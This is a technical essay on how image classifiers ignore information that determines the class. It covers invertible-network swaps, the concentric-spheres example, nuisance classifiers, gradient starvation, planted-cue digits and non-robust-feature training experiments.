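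The derivative of i-RevNet suggests that the distance could be small. For a typical ImageNet photograph, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon computed the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how strongly the final representation responds to tiny changes of the image in each of 150,528 perpendicular directions. The 1,000 most responsive directions account for 80% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the 10,000 most responsive account for 97%. Replacing one photograph's logits with another's takes only a slight change to the picture if the logits respond mainly to these directions, but a large change if they depend on the weak ones. The ImageNet swaps still show the appearance image, which fits the first case better, but measuring the pixel distance would give better evidence than looking at a figure.

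### Are the constructed images natural?

Metameric sampling assumes that any value of z_s can go with any value of z_n, but in natural images the two may be dependent. Suppose that all real images in the two-number example lie close to (1, 2) or (3, 1). Their outputs then lie close to (1, 3) or (3, 10), and the combination (3, 3) never occurs. Inverting (3, 3) gives x₂ = −6, which is unlike any value in the data and impossible if x₂ is a brightness. The construction for photographs also does not keep pixel values in the permitted range.

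The reading notes *Adversarial Examples* (2019) mention the lack of independence but add that, in practice, the constructed images look like plausible natural images. That is again a judgment by eye. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues show examples of the images but don't count how often people would name the appearance image's class, or any class. "Almost any image" is therefore an impression from examples, with no error rate. One clear example is enough to show that such images exist, but the examples are weak evidence of how common they are among all possible swaps. Tramèr and colleagues' rule of accepting a new label only when most raters agree could be applied here unchanged, and would also show how many swaps belong in the "garbage class".

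Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon also used i-RevNet to invert outputs that no photograph had produced. They took the final representations of two images, computed points on the straight line between them and inverted each point. Most of the pictures were recognisable, but they were noisy, even when the two original images differed only by a small deformation. Swapped images look cleaner, possibly because a swap leaves 99.3% of the appearance image's numbers unchanged, while moving halfway along the line changes all 150,528.

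On natural images, class scores also contain far more information than the class, which is another reason to expect z_s and z_n to be dependent. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to generate a 64 × 64 picture from only the logits of an ImageNet classifier and random noise. They did this for an ordinary ResNet-152, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and Inception-V3, another standard network. They trained the second network against a third, which learned to distinguish generated pictures from real ones and to check whether each picture matched its logits.

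The pictures preserved colour, texture and background, and at a glance conveyed much the same thing as the original photograph. They did not preserve whether the scene was mirrored, the exact positions of objects, or the number of hockey players or dogs. Changing the random noise while keeping the logits fixed mostly altered pose, size and position. These pictures suggest that an ordinary classifier mostly discards the information it should.

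This result is compatible with the swaps because the logits narrow down the picture a great deal among natural images but hardly restrict it among all possible inputs. The drawing network learned from photographs, so it returns a picture that is likely for those logits among natural images. A swapped image has exactly the logits of its reference, so any network that draws from logits alone would have to give the same range of pictures for both, and would draw the reference.

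However, the drawings are not exact inverses. When Teterwak and colleagues passed drawings of correctly classified photographs back through the networks, the ordinary ResNet-152 gave the original label to only 49.3% of them, and the adversarially trained network to 54%. A drawing that gets a different label cannot have the same logits as the original. The method therefore shows what usually goes with given logits, but does not map their pre-image.

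### Does the result carry over to ordinary networks?

According to the 2019 reading notes, the work's main weakness is that hardly anyone classifies images with fully invertible networks, and it is unclear whether findings about them apply to standard networks. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues respond with a gradient search on a ResNet-152, which shows that the collisions are not limited to networks with coupling layers. However, the search finds only approximate matches and does not fully describe the pre-image.

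Some evidence also suggests that invertible and ordinary networks process images similarly before the final layer. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon trained two simple classifiers on the representations of 100 ImageNet classes at each depth, a linear one and one that copies the label of the nearest training image. Accuracy rose with depth in a similar way for i-RevNet and an ordinary ResNet. Ordinary training thus seems to separate the classes whether or not the architecture can discard information.

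A swap is possible without coupling layers. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) invert fully connected digit classifiers with one, two and six layers. They start from the desired class probabilities and work backwards. At each layer, they first undo the activation function. They use SELU because, unlike ReLU, it never maps two values to one. They then undo the weighted sums with the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest input that produces the required output. They also add a random vector from the null space of the weights, which changes the layer's input but not its output. They then run the image forward through the network to check the result.

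The null-space part plays the role of z_n. For a single layer with weights W, one could fill it from a real image instead of at random:

x = x_app + W⁺(W·x_ref − W·x_app),

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse. This x has the output of the reference and keeps the part of the appearance image that W does not register. Deeper networks would need the same step at each layer, and a step can fail when the activation function cannot produce the required value.

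Pattichis and colleagues used random null-space vectors, and their images look nothing like the swapped ones. Their inputs for the one-layer network somewhat resembled digits. Those for the two-layer and six-layer networks looked like noise, although each gave at least 0.9 probability to the intended digit. A root-finding method also produced noise when applied to two vision transformers that had been trained further on MNIST and reached 95.7% and 99.8% accuracy. The appearance of a pre-image depends on the values chosen for the free directions. The ImageNet swaps look clear because 149,528 of the values used to construct each one came from a clear picture instead of being random.

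At any layer, an ordinary network may lose the information that distinguishes two images, and later layers cannot recover it. A fully invertible network always keeps that information in z_n, where a second classifier can be trained to look for it.

### How exact is a computed inverse?

In exact arithmetic, the swapped image has the same logits as the reference. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so adding t(x₁) and later subtracting it may not return exactly the same x₂. Any error then passes through the remaining layers.

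The reconstruction error for i-RevNet is tiny. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon ran images forward through the network and back, then divided the length of the difference vector between the original and the reconstruction by the length of the original image vector. This relative error averaged 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the ImageNet validation photographs and 5 × 10⁻⁶ on 10,000 images of random noise. For a picture with pixel values around 120, an error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is less than a thousandth of a brightness level.

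Other invertible networks do much worse. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, compared *additive* coupling, the kind described above, with *affine* coupling, which also multiplies:

y₂ = x₂ · g(s(x₁)) + t(x₁).

Here s is another small network and g turns its output into a non-zero factor. Undoing the layer means dividing by that factor, which magnifies errors when the factor is small. In their example, every layer multiplies by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After eight such layers, the original x₂ contributes a hundred-millionth of its value to the result. Single precision holds about seven digits, so this contribution is lost and no inverse can recover x₂.

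In general, if the forward pass makes an error δ and the inverse pass adds an error δ₂, the reconstruction is off by at most

Lip(F⁻¹)·‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖,

where Lip(F⁻¹) is the largest factor by which the inverse can stretch the distance between two points. An additive layer stretches by at most 1 + Lip(t) in either direction. For affine layers no such limit holds over all inputs.

Behrmann and colleagues then trained invertible networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. The networks use different types of coupling, and some shuffle the channels between layers while others mix them with a learned linear map.

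| Coupling and mixing | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, shuffled | 88.35% | 0.00011 | 0.029 |
| Additive, learned map | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Affine, shuffled | 87.64% | not a number | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Affine, learned map | 89.07% | infinite | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Affine, learned map, with stability penalty | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 |

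The failures don't show up in the accuracy. Classification doesn't require a stable inverse, and shrinking some directions almost to zero may even help a network group images by class. The penalty in the last row discourages large differences between the outputs for an input and a slightly shifted copy, in both the forward and inverse directions. It restored invertibility without reducing accuracy. i-RevNet uses additive coupling, which puts it in the safer group, though the second row shows that additive networks can also drift.

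Affine coupling is still used, with precautions. *Deep Invertible Autoencoders for Dimensionality Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) limits the scale factor to prevent instability. *OPINE* (2026), which studies turbulent flows, found that affine layers were more accurate and faster to invert than two alternatives.

A swap is a harder test of the inverse than these round trips, because it inverts a combination of variables that may be far from any output a photograph produces. Behrmann and colleagues found that Glow, an image generator with affine coupling, reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly after training on CIFAR-10, but returned infinite values for all images of random noise, 37% of pictures of textures and 25% of photographs of places. The small error of i-RevNet on noise is reassuring here, because noise is also far from the training data.

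The look of a swapped image doesn't show whether the inversion was numerically accurate. *Embracing the chaos* (2023) studies variational flows, which are long chains of invertible maps used in statistics. Numerical error in these flows grows exponentially with depth. In the paper's examples, it became as large as the data within 100 steps, yet the samples still looked reasonable. The direct way to check a swap is to run the constructed image forward through the network and compare its logits with the reference's, which takes one more pass.

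Additive coupling can avoid rounding error entirely in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents values as whole multiples of a small unit. Subtracting the same t(x₁) then restores x₂ exactly. But the match would apply only to the raw output of the inverse, because an ordinary picture file stores whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. Rounding to these levels changes each pixel value by about 0.3 levels on average, hundreds of times more than i-RevNet's inversion error, and any value outside the range has to be cut off. How far the logits move depends on the network's sensitivity to small changes. In the additive CIFAR-10 network with a learned map, the largest singular value was 4,400, so a tiny change in the worst direction would grow 4,400-fold by the final layer.

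## What the ignored variables contain

A fully invertible network loses no information between the pixels and its final layer, so whatever the class scores leave out must be in the nuisance variables z_n. These variables might contain only background and pose, or they might also contain evidence of the class. This is hard to determine for photographs because no formula gives their true class. Such a formula exists for points on two concentric spheres, so one can calculate how a classifier ignores part of what determines the class and still passes every test.

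### A classifier that leaves out one coordinate

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task, in which a classifier must identify which sphere a random point came from. Jacobsen and colleagues use it to isolate invariance, with a classifier that reads every coordinate except the last.

Take radii 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. The classifier computes

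r = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₉₉²)

and outputs "inner" if r is below 5.5 and "outer" otherwise. An inner point with x₁₀₀ = 0 has r = 1. Changing x₁₀₀ to √99 ≈ 9.95 puts the point on the outer sphere, because 1 + 99 = 10². But r is still 1, so the output is still "inner". The same move works from any inner point. If its last coordinate is a, the new value is √(99 + a²), which lies between 9.95 and 10.

This example avoids the ambiguity of feature adversaries and swaps, in which one change to the image may cancel another, because r does not depend on x₁₀₀. The classifier is also not oversensitive. To change its output, an inner point has to move at least 4.5, raising r from at most 1 to 5.5, and a typical outer point has to move about 4.45. A perfect classifier that compares the full distance with 5.5 has a margin of 4.5 on both sides, so the two classifiers are almost equally robust to small perturbations,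 even though one ignores x₁₀₀.

### Why random tests miss the error

The classifier is wrong about an outer point only if r is below 5.5. Since the squares of all 100 coordinates add up to 100, this requires

x₁₀₀² > 100 − 5.5² = 69.75,

so x₁₀₀ must exceed about 8.35 in size. That is very rare. The 100 squares average 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, one coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions is close to normally distributed with variance 1/n. At radius 10 and n = 100 the variance is 1, and an error needs a coordinate more than 8.35 standard deviations from zero. The normal curve gives this a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

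Even that estimate is far too high, because the normal curve is a poor approximation so far from the centre. The exact density of t = x₁₀₀/10 is proportional to (1 − t²)^48.5, which gives an error probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ for a random outer point. Testing a billion such points every second since the Big Bang would have produced about one error on average. Inner points never produce errors, because their r cannot exceed 1.

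A classifier can ignore much more than one coordinate, because each coordinate gives a little evidence about the radius and a sample of them is enough. A classifier that reads only ten of the 100 coordinates, and outputs "outer" when their norm exceeds 1, is right about every inner point and wrong about roughly one outer point in 7,500. Gilmer and colleagues used a harder version of the task, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and calculated that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier could ignore 62% of the input and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

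The ignored coordinate, x₁₀₀, also carries evidence about the class. Its typical size is 0.1 on the inner sphere and 1 on the outer one, so guessing "outer" whenever x₁₀₀ exceeds 0.22 in size is right about 90% of the time. Even so, x₁₀₀ is a nuisance variable for this classifier. Ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy on random points, because r already determines the class.

### The same failure in trained networks

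The classifier above has its blind direction by design. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a fully invertible network on the spheres and got 100% accuracy on test points, yet they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. The network's decision boundary looked right in a plane through two random data points, but it failed in a plane through a reference point and a point made from it by swapping nuisance variables. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables, did not fail in that plane, so the information the first classifier needed was still in the network. The distance from the centre gives the true class, so this result does not depend on anyone's impression of a picture.

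Gilmer and colleagues also found hidden errors in an ordinary ReLU network. They trained it on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors by moving points in gradient steps, rescaling after each step to keep each point on its sphere and in its true class. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These are errors of oversensitivity, but the network also confidently labelled as inner some points more than 2 from the centre, though the outer sphere's radius is 1.3.

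A simpler network from the same work has both faults in one formula. It squares its hidden features and adds them up, so after a rotation of the input its decision boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates. The network is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. If an α is below 0.59, the network responds too weakly in that direction and places some outer points inside. If it is above 1, the network responds too strongly and places some inner points outside. On random points, a weight that is too small and another that is too large compensate for each other, so accuracy depends mostly on their average.

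After training on a million points, this network made no errors on 20 million random test points, though most of its 500 weights were outside the permitted range. Training on 50 million points brought all the weights within that range. So more data can remove the fault when the network's form matches the true rule. The ReLU network had seen just as many points and still had errors.

### Reading the digit from the nuisance variables

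There is no formula for the true class of an MNIST digit, but one can test whether the nuisance variables contain the label. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a fully invertible network on the digits in the ordinary way, then trained a *nuisance classifier* to predict the label from z_n alone. Its test error was 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the network's own class scores. On the 10,000 test digits that is 34 errors against 39, a difference too small to show that either is better. The variables the network ignores therefore identify the digit about as well as the ones it uses.

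Much of this is expected, because even an untrained invertible network, such as a random rotation, leaves nearly the whole picture in its nuisance variables. Training therefore need not have put the label into z_n, but it may have made the label easier to read there. A random rotation scrambles the arrangement of the pixels, so a classifier would probably do worse on its output. Training a nuisance classifier on the nuisance variables of an untrained network would measure this effect. When Jacobsen and colleagues retrained the network with an objective that discourages label information in z_n, the nuisance error rose to 27.70%, so the architecture does not force the label to remain so readable there.

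A nuisance classifier that succeeds proves that the label is present, but failure doesn't prove that it is absent, because the classifier may be too weak to detect it.

The nuisance classifier gives a swapped digit the same label as its appearance image, because the two have exactly the same nuisance variables. Where people agree that the swapped digit looks like its appearance image, the nuisance classifier will nearly always be right, and the original classifier will be wrong whenever the two source images show different digits. Replacing the original classifier with the nuisance classifier would not solve the problem, because the nuisance classifier also reduces a long list of numbers to a few scores, which different digits may share.

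### One label stored twice

Jacobsen and colleagues describe the situation with mutual information. I(y;x) is the number of bits by which knowing x reduces uncertainty about the label y. An invertible network preserves all of x in z_s and z_n together, and the chain rule splits the total into two parts:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s).

The first term is the information about the label contained in the logits, and the second is the additional information about the label that the nuisance variables provide given the logits.

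Suppose there are two equally common classes, so the label is one bit. The logit variable holds this bit, and one of the nuisance variables holds a copy. Then I(y;z_s) and I(y;z_n) are both 1, because either copy determines the class. But I(y;z_n|z_s) = 0, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. The sum I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s) is therefore one bit, which is all the information in the label.

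Pairing the logit variable of one random image with the nuisance variables of another produces swapped images in which the two copies of the class differ half the time. If people see the class stored in the nuisance variables, as they seem to with real swaps, the logit variable no longer has any relation to what they see.

| Images | I(y;z_s) | I(y;z_n) | I(y;z_n given z_s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
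| Swapped at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two rows use the same network weights and differ only in the images, but the whole bit has moved from the first term of the sum to the second. A calculation on normal data does not predict this shift, because the second term is zero there. The unconditional quantity I(y;z_n) does reveal the spare copy, and the nuisance classifier tests this quantity.

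The MNIST error rates put limits on the real quantities. If the ten digits are equally common, naming one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. By Fano's inequality, a classifier with error rate e leaves at most

−e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) + e·log₂ 9

bits of uncertainty about the label. For e = 0.39% this is 0.05 bits. The logits thus hold at least 3.27 of the 3.32 bits, and the same calculation for the nuisance classifier gives at least as much for z_n. On normal digits, the nuisance variables can add at most 0.05 bits to the logits. Almost nothing is missing from the logits until a swap makes the copies disagree.

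### Why training has no use for the second copy

Classifiers usually learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose an image contains two cues, each +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and they always agree in the training data. The network sees the first cue at ten times the scale of the second, perhaps because it covers more of the picture, and computes the score 10·a·s₁ + b·s₂ from cues s₁ and s₂ with adjustable weights a and b. On every training image, the score in favour of the correct class is

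m = 10a + b,

and the loss is log(1 + e^−m).

The loss depends only on this sum, so it is the same for a network that uses both cues and one that reaches the same m with the first cue alone. Gradient descent favours the first cue because its weight grows faster. The gradient is 10/(1 + e^m) for a and 1/(1 + e^m) for b, so if both weights start at zero, a always stays ten times as large as b. The first cue then contributes 10a to the score and the second only a/10, a hundredth as much. By the time m reaches 7, both gradients have fallen to about 1/550 of their initial values, and b barely grows any further. If the cues later disagree, the score keeps the sign of the first cue and 98% of its normal size.

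The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* named this effect *gradient starvation*. It analyses a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class, but the network does not become confident about an example that has only the rarer feature. In an example where the light intensity of an image correlated with whether it showed a cat or a dog, the network did not learn features such as whiskers.

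*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of the effect for wide networks that behave linearly in their weights. When the learning of two features is coupled, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In the paper's small experiment with two-dimensional points, moving the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them, made a 500-unit network ignore the vertical axis. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not make the network use that axis. The paper lists excessive invariance among the consequences of the effect, but ignoring weaker features can also prevent overfitting.

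Training with cross-entropy can even introduce errors into a network that had none. Gilmer and colleagues started their squaring network with weights that classified every point on the spheres correctly. The loss was small but not zero, so training continued to adjust the weights. The average loss on test points fell, but after 1,000 steps the researchers could find errors.

Starvation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Other theoretical work attributes the problem to cross-entropy training's tendency to find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that an easily available feature can dominate a network's output even when the margin is controlled.

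If the training objective is responsible, an objective that requires a model of the whole image should help. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained image generators for each class and chose the class under which a new image was most probable. Learning a single cue is not enough for this task, because the generators must also model the rest of the picture. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group (such as water birds on land) was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. On a set of celebrity photographs, the advantage over the best rival method was only half a percentage point. The generators also had a different architecture and did better on ordinary Waterbirds images, so the objective may not account for the whole gain.

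### Digits with a planted cue

Jacobsen and colleagues added a second cue to the class of each MNIST training digit to study, in a controlled setting, which cue a network uses. In one version of the resulting dataset, *shiftMNIST*, each training digit has a single extra pixel whose position indicates the class. In the other, each class of digit has its own type of background texture. The digit's shape is still present in both versions, so either cue alone identifies the class during training. At test time, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

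| Planted cue | Change at test time | ResNet test error |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | Removed | 73.80% |
| Background texture | Randomised | 87.83% |

Guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90%. An ordinary ResNet easily learns to read MNIST digits when shape is the only cue, so the task was not too hard. Without the pixel, the network has only the shape to use, and its 26% accuracy suggests that it learned a little about shape. In the texture version, by contrast, the wrong cue is still present and competes with the shape. If every texture is equally likely, a network that uses only texture should be wrong 90% of the time, and the observed error is close to that.

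Neither change involves a search for a perturbation, so there can be no hidden pattern of the kind that gradient descent finds. The network still shows both faults. It is oversensitive, because removing one pixel changes the prediction even though the digit is the same. It is also invariant to shape, since it labels a 3 as a 7 when the 3 is placed on the background that belonged to the 7s.

Nothing in the training data indicates that the label refers to the shape, so no learner could settle the question from these images alone. A person who had never seen numerals might also sort the pictures by texture. One can therefore blame the data rather than the network, but the network still makes errors on the test images. This objection also applies less to ordinary photographs, where the background rarely predicts the class perfectly and the label follows the object when the two conflict.

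Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied how such exceptions affect the choice. They treat a trained network as a way to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits per image for the labels it fails to predict. A simple colour rule is cheap to describe but leaves more errors than a rule about shape. The shape rule becomes the better choice when the number of training images exceeds

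(extra bits to describe the shape rule) / (bits per image that it saves).

If the shape rule costs 3,000 more bits and saves 0.3 bits per image, for example, the change comes at 10,000 images.

Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with an imperfect colour cue and, in separate runs, with a small watermark that was more predictive than the shape but took many patterns to learn. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues closely matched the predictions (correlation 0.976), although the networks switched gradually. A noisier colour cue led to an earlier switch to shape. With the watermark, more data eventually led networks to switch from shape to the watermark. In shiftMNIST the planted cue is always right during training, so the shape rule saves no bits and the formula gives no finite dataset size for a switch. By this theory, more training images of the same kind would not lead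 the network to use shape.

### Can 1,000 logits hold an image?

One could object that the swaps on photographs show only that the nuisance variables have more space to hold the picture, since they make up over 99% of the final layer.

The logits only have to identify the image's class, not store the whole picture. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and 1,000 logits at 32 bits each can store 32,000 bits. They therefore have ample room for the correct class label, including that of a swapped image. The small number of logits may explain why a swapped image resembles its appearance image, but not why the class scores don't reflect what people see in it.

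Teterwak and colleagues generated recognisable pictures from the logits of ordinary photographs, which indicates that these logits also carry far more than ten bits of information. The amount depends on training as well as on the number of logits. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images from two networks with the same architecture and 1,000 logits each, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. They judged the adversarially trained network's reconstruction closer to the original in 76.5% of comparisons.

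The same is true of newer models that answer questions about images. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three such models scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders and asked whether a particular object was present. Here each logit is the score of a possible next word or part of a word. They then trained linear classifiers, called *probes*, to recover other facts from the highest logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, probes given only the scores for "yes" and "no" identified the object's size with 56% accuracy, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With about 70 logits, accuracy rose to 81%. The logits also contained some information about the background. Guesses of the number of other objects were off by 1.27 on average, compared with 2.00 for a baseline that ignored the logits.

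A one-word answer doesn't require any of this information, and its presence doesn't mean that the model used it. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probes measure whether information is available in a representation, not whether it affects the output.

### Absent, redundant or unused

"The classifier ignores the shape" can mean that the logits contain no information about shape, that the information outside the logits only repeats what is in them, or that information about shape is available but doesn't affect the decision. Each of these claims needs a different test.

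| Claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the logits | Try to recover it from the logits, with several kinds of decoder | The sign of x₁₀₀ in the spheres example |
| Present but redundant | Compare predictions of the label from z_n, from z_s and from both | The second copy of the label in normal MNIST digits |
| Present but unused | Change that information alone and see whether the output changes | The shape of a digit, if the network reads only its texture |

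A quantity can be recoverable from the logits even if the logits don't respond to it. In the spheres example, the classifier that uses 99 coordinates ignores x₁₀₀, yet on normal points its feature r determines the size of x₁₀₀. If r = 0.99, such a point must be on the inner sphere, so x₁₀₀ must be √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14 or −0.14. A decoder trained on normal points could learn this formula and recover the size of x₁₀₀ perfectly. If someone then moved the point to the outer sphere by changing x₁₀₀ to 9.95, r would still be 0.99 and the decoder would still return 0.14.

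Redundancy also depends on the images. In the planted-cue digits, shape is redundant during training because the texture already gives the label. Once the textures are random, shape is the only evidence of the class, but a network that uses only texture still ignores it.

The ResNet's high error on those digits could mean that its last hidden layer lacks information about shape, or that the final layer doesn't use it. A fully invertible network would have to keep this information somewhere in its final layer, but an ordinary ResNet may have discarded it earlier. One could test this by freezing the hidden layers and training a new final layer on digits with random textures. If the error fell sharply, the information was present and the old final layer failed to use it. If the error stayed high, the hidden layers had probably lost the information or encoded it in a form that a linear layer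 cannot use, and repairing the classifier would mean retraining them too.

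## Training new classifiers on images with matched features

A match found by gradient descent might depend on a quirk of one network's weights, or it might copy patterns that help identify the class in ordinary photographs. One way to tell which is to train a new classifier only on matched images and test it on ordinary ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and with a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

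### Building the two training sets

For each training image x with label y, Ilyas and colleagues drew another training image at random, whatever its class. Starting from this image, they searched for the image x_r that minimises

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where g is the network up to its penultimate layer, the one just before the logits. They then put x_r into the new training set with the label y. So x is the reference image, and the label always comes from the reference.

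On CIFAR-10, the search took 1,000 steps, each with a Euclidean length of 0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1. On the reduced ImageNet, it took 2,000 steps of length 1. After each step, the researchers clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. Unlike Sabour and colleagues, they set no limit on the total change. The 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 have a combined length of 100, which is more than the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, √3,072 ≈ 55.

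Because the search starts from a random image, whatever it leaves unchanged has no relation to y, so only what it adds can help a classifier learn the labels. This assumes that matching g does not also alter patterns that g does not use, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

They built the *robust set* with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the *non-robust set* with an ordinary one. The adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used perturbations of length up to 0.5, or about two brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly. Images in the robust set resemble their references, so their labels look right, while images in the non-robust set still look more like the randomly chosen images they started from. Because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, about nine in ten labels in the non-robust set look wrong to a person.

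### Inverting the features of adversarially trained networks

Engstrom and colleagues found the same difference in appearance on larger images. They ran the same kind of search for 10,000 steps and capped the total change at 1,000. This cap had no effect, because two images of 224 by 224 pixels are at most 388 apart. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the resulting image resembled the reference whether the search started from another photograph or from random noise.

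The search did not penalise unnatural images, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi had needed such a penalty to get recognisable reconstructions from ordinary networks. It also worked when the reference was a structured random pattern or an image from a class absent from the training data. The adversarially trained representation therefore seems to preserve general visual appearance, including details not needed to tell the training classes apart.

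Engstrom and colleagues also matched mixtures of two images' representations,

λ·R(x₁) + (1 − λ)·R(x₂),

where R is the representation and λ runs from 0 to 1. For the adversarially trained network, the resulting pictures changed plausibly from one image to the other, without the double exposure that comes from averaging pixels. For the ordinary network, they looked much like the pixel averages from which the search had started.

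Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 98.01% to 92.39% on the reduced ImageNet, and from 76.13% to 57.90% on the full ImageNet. The evidence for recognisable inversions consists of sample pictures, not tests with people. Nanda and colleagues' matches show that a search with a different objective can give less recognisable results.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. They also attacked the test images with perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the percentage of attacked images it still labels correctly.

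| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Non-robust set, started from photographs | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust set, started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |
| Robust set, started from photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
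| Robust set, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

The classifier trained on the non-robust set classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, although most of its training labels had looked wrong. It was slightly more accurate than the classifier trained on the robust set, but it had almost no robustness. The classifier trained on the robust set had some robustness without adversarial training. Other architectures gave the same results on both sets, so the images do not merely encode the weights of a particular ResNet-50.

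Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 81.5% with the non-robust set and 84.5% with the robust set.

### The sets made with label attacks

The same work by Ilyas and colleagues is better known for an experiment that does not match features. They changed each CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the changed images with those wrong labels. The new classifier was right on 63.3% of ordinary test images when they chose the labels at random, and on 43.7% when they always relabelled each class as the next one in the list.

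The fixed relabelling is a stricter test than random labels or random starting images, which only make the visible content useless for predicting the label. Under the fixed relabelling, what a person sees in the images consistently predicts the wrong label, so a classifier that learned from it would get ordinary images wrong.

The attacks only have to change the label, whereas feature matching copies the whole penultimate representation of a particular photograph and has no distance limit. These differences may explain why the non-robust set gave a much more accurate classifier. The two experiments are easy to confuse because the appendix uses the same symbol for the non-robust set and a label-attack set.

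In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version on five sets of medical images. All five new classifiers scored well above chance. On tissue images, for example, accuracy averaged over the classes was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing.

### Patterns in the data or the network's own rule

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. They call a pattern *useful* if its value f(x) correlates with the label y = ±1, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful pattern is *robust* if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each image. Otherwise, it is a *non-robust feature*. On this account, the search copies the reference's non-robust features into the starting image. A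 new classifier learns these features and can use them on ordinary photographs, which also contain them.

In the two-pixel example, the network's feature was 10·x₁, while people judged images by x₂. Suppose real dark images have x₁ = 0.50 and real light ones have x₁ = 0.55. Matching a dark image to a light one raises its x₁ to 0.55. A new classifier that learns from such images to use x₁ will also classify real images correctly.

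However, a new classifier can succeed even if x₁ predicts nothing in real images. Suppose x₁ is 0.50 in all of them, x₂ is 0.10 in dark images and 0.90 in light ones, and the network computes 10·x₁ + x₂. It classifies real images perfectly thanks to x₂, and its strong response to x₁ is an accident that ordinary tests never reveal. The search changes almost only x₁, because the feature responds to it ten times as strongly. The constructed images are approximately these:

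| Starting image | Reference and label | x₁ | x₂ | 10·x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Light | 0.58 | 0.10 | 5.9 |
| Light | Light | 0.50 | 0.90 | 5.9 |
| Light | Dark | 0.42 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

The straight boundary that separates these four images with the widest margin is 10·x₁ + x₂ = 5.5. A new classifier with this boundary classifies every real image correctly, whereas one that used only x₁ would be useless on real images. The new classifier has recovered the first network's rule, including its accidental part.

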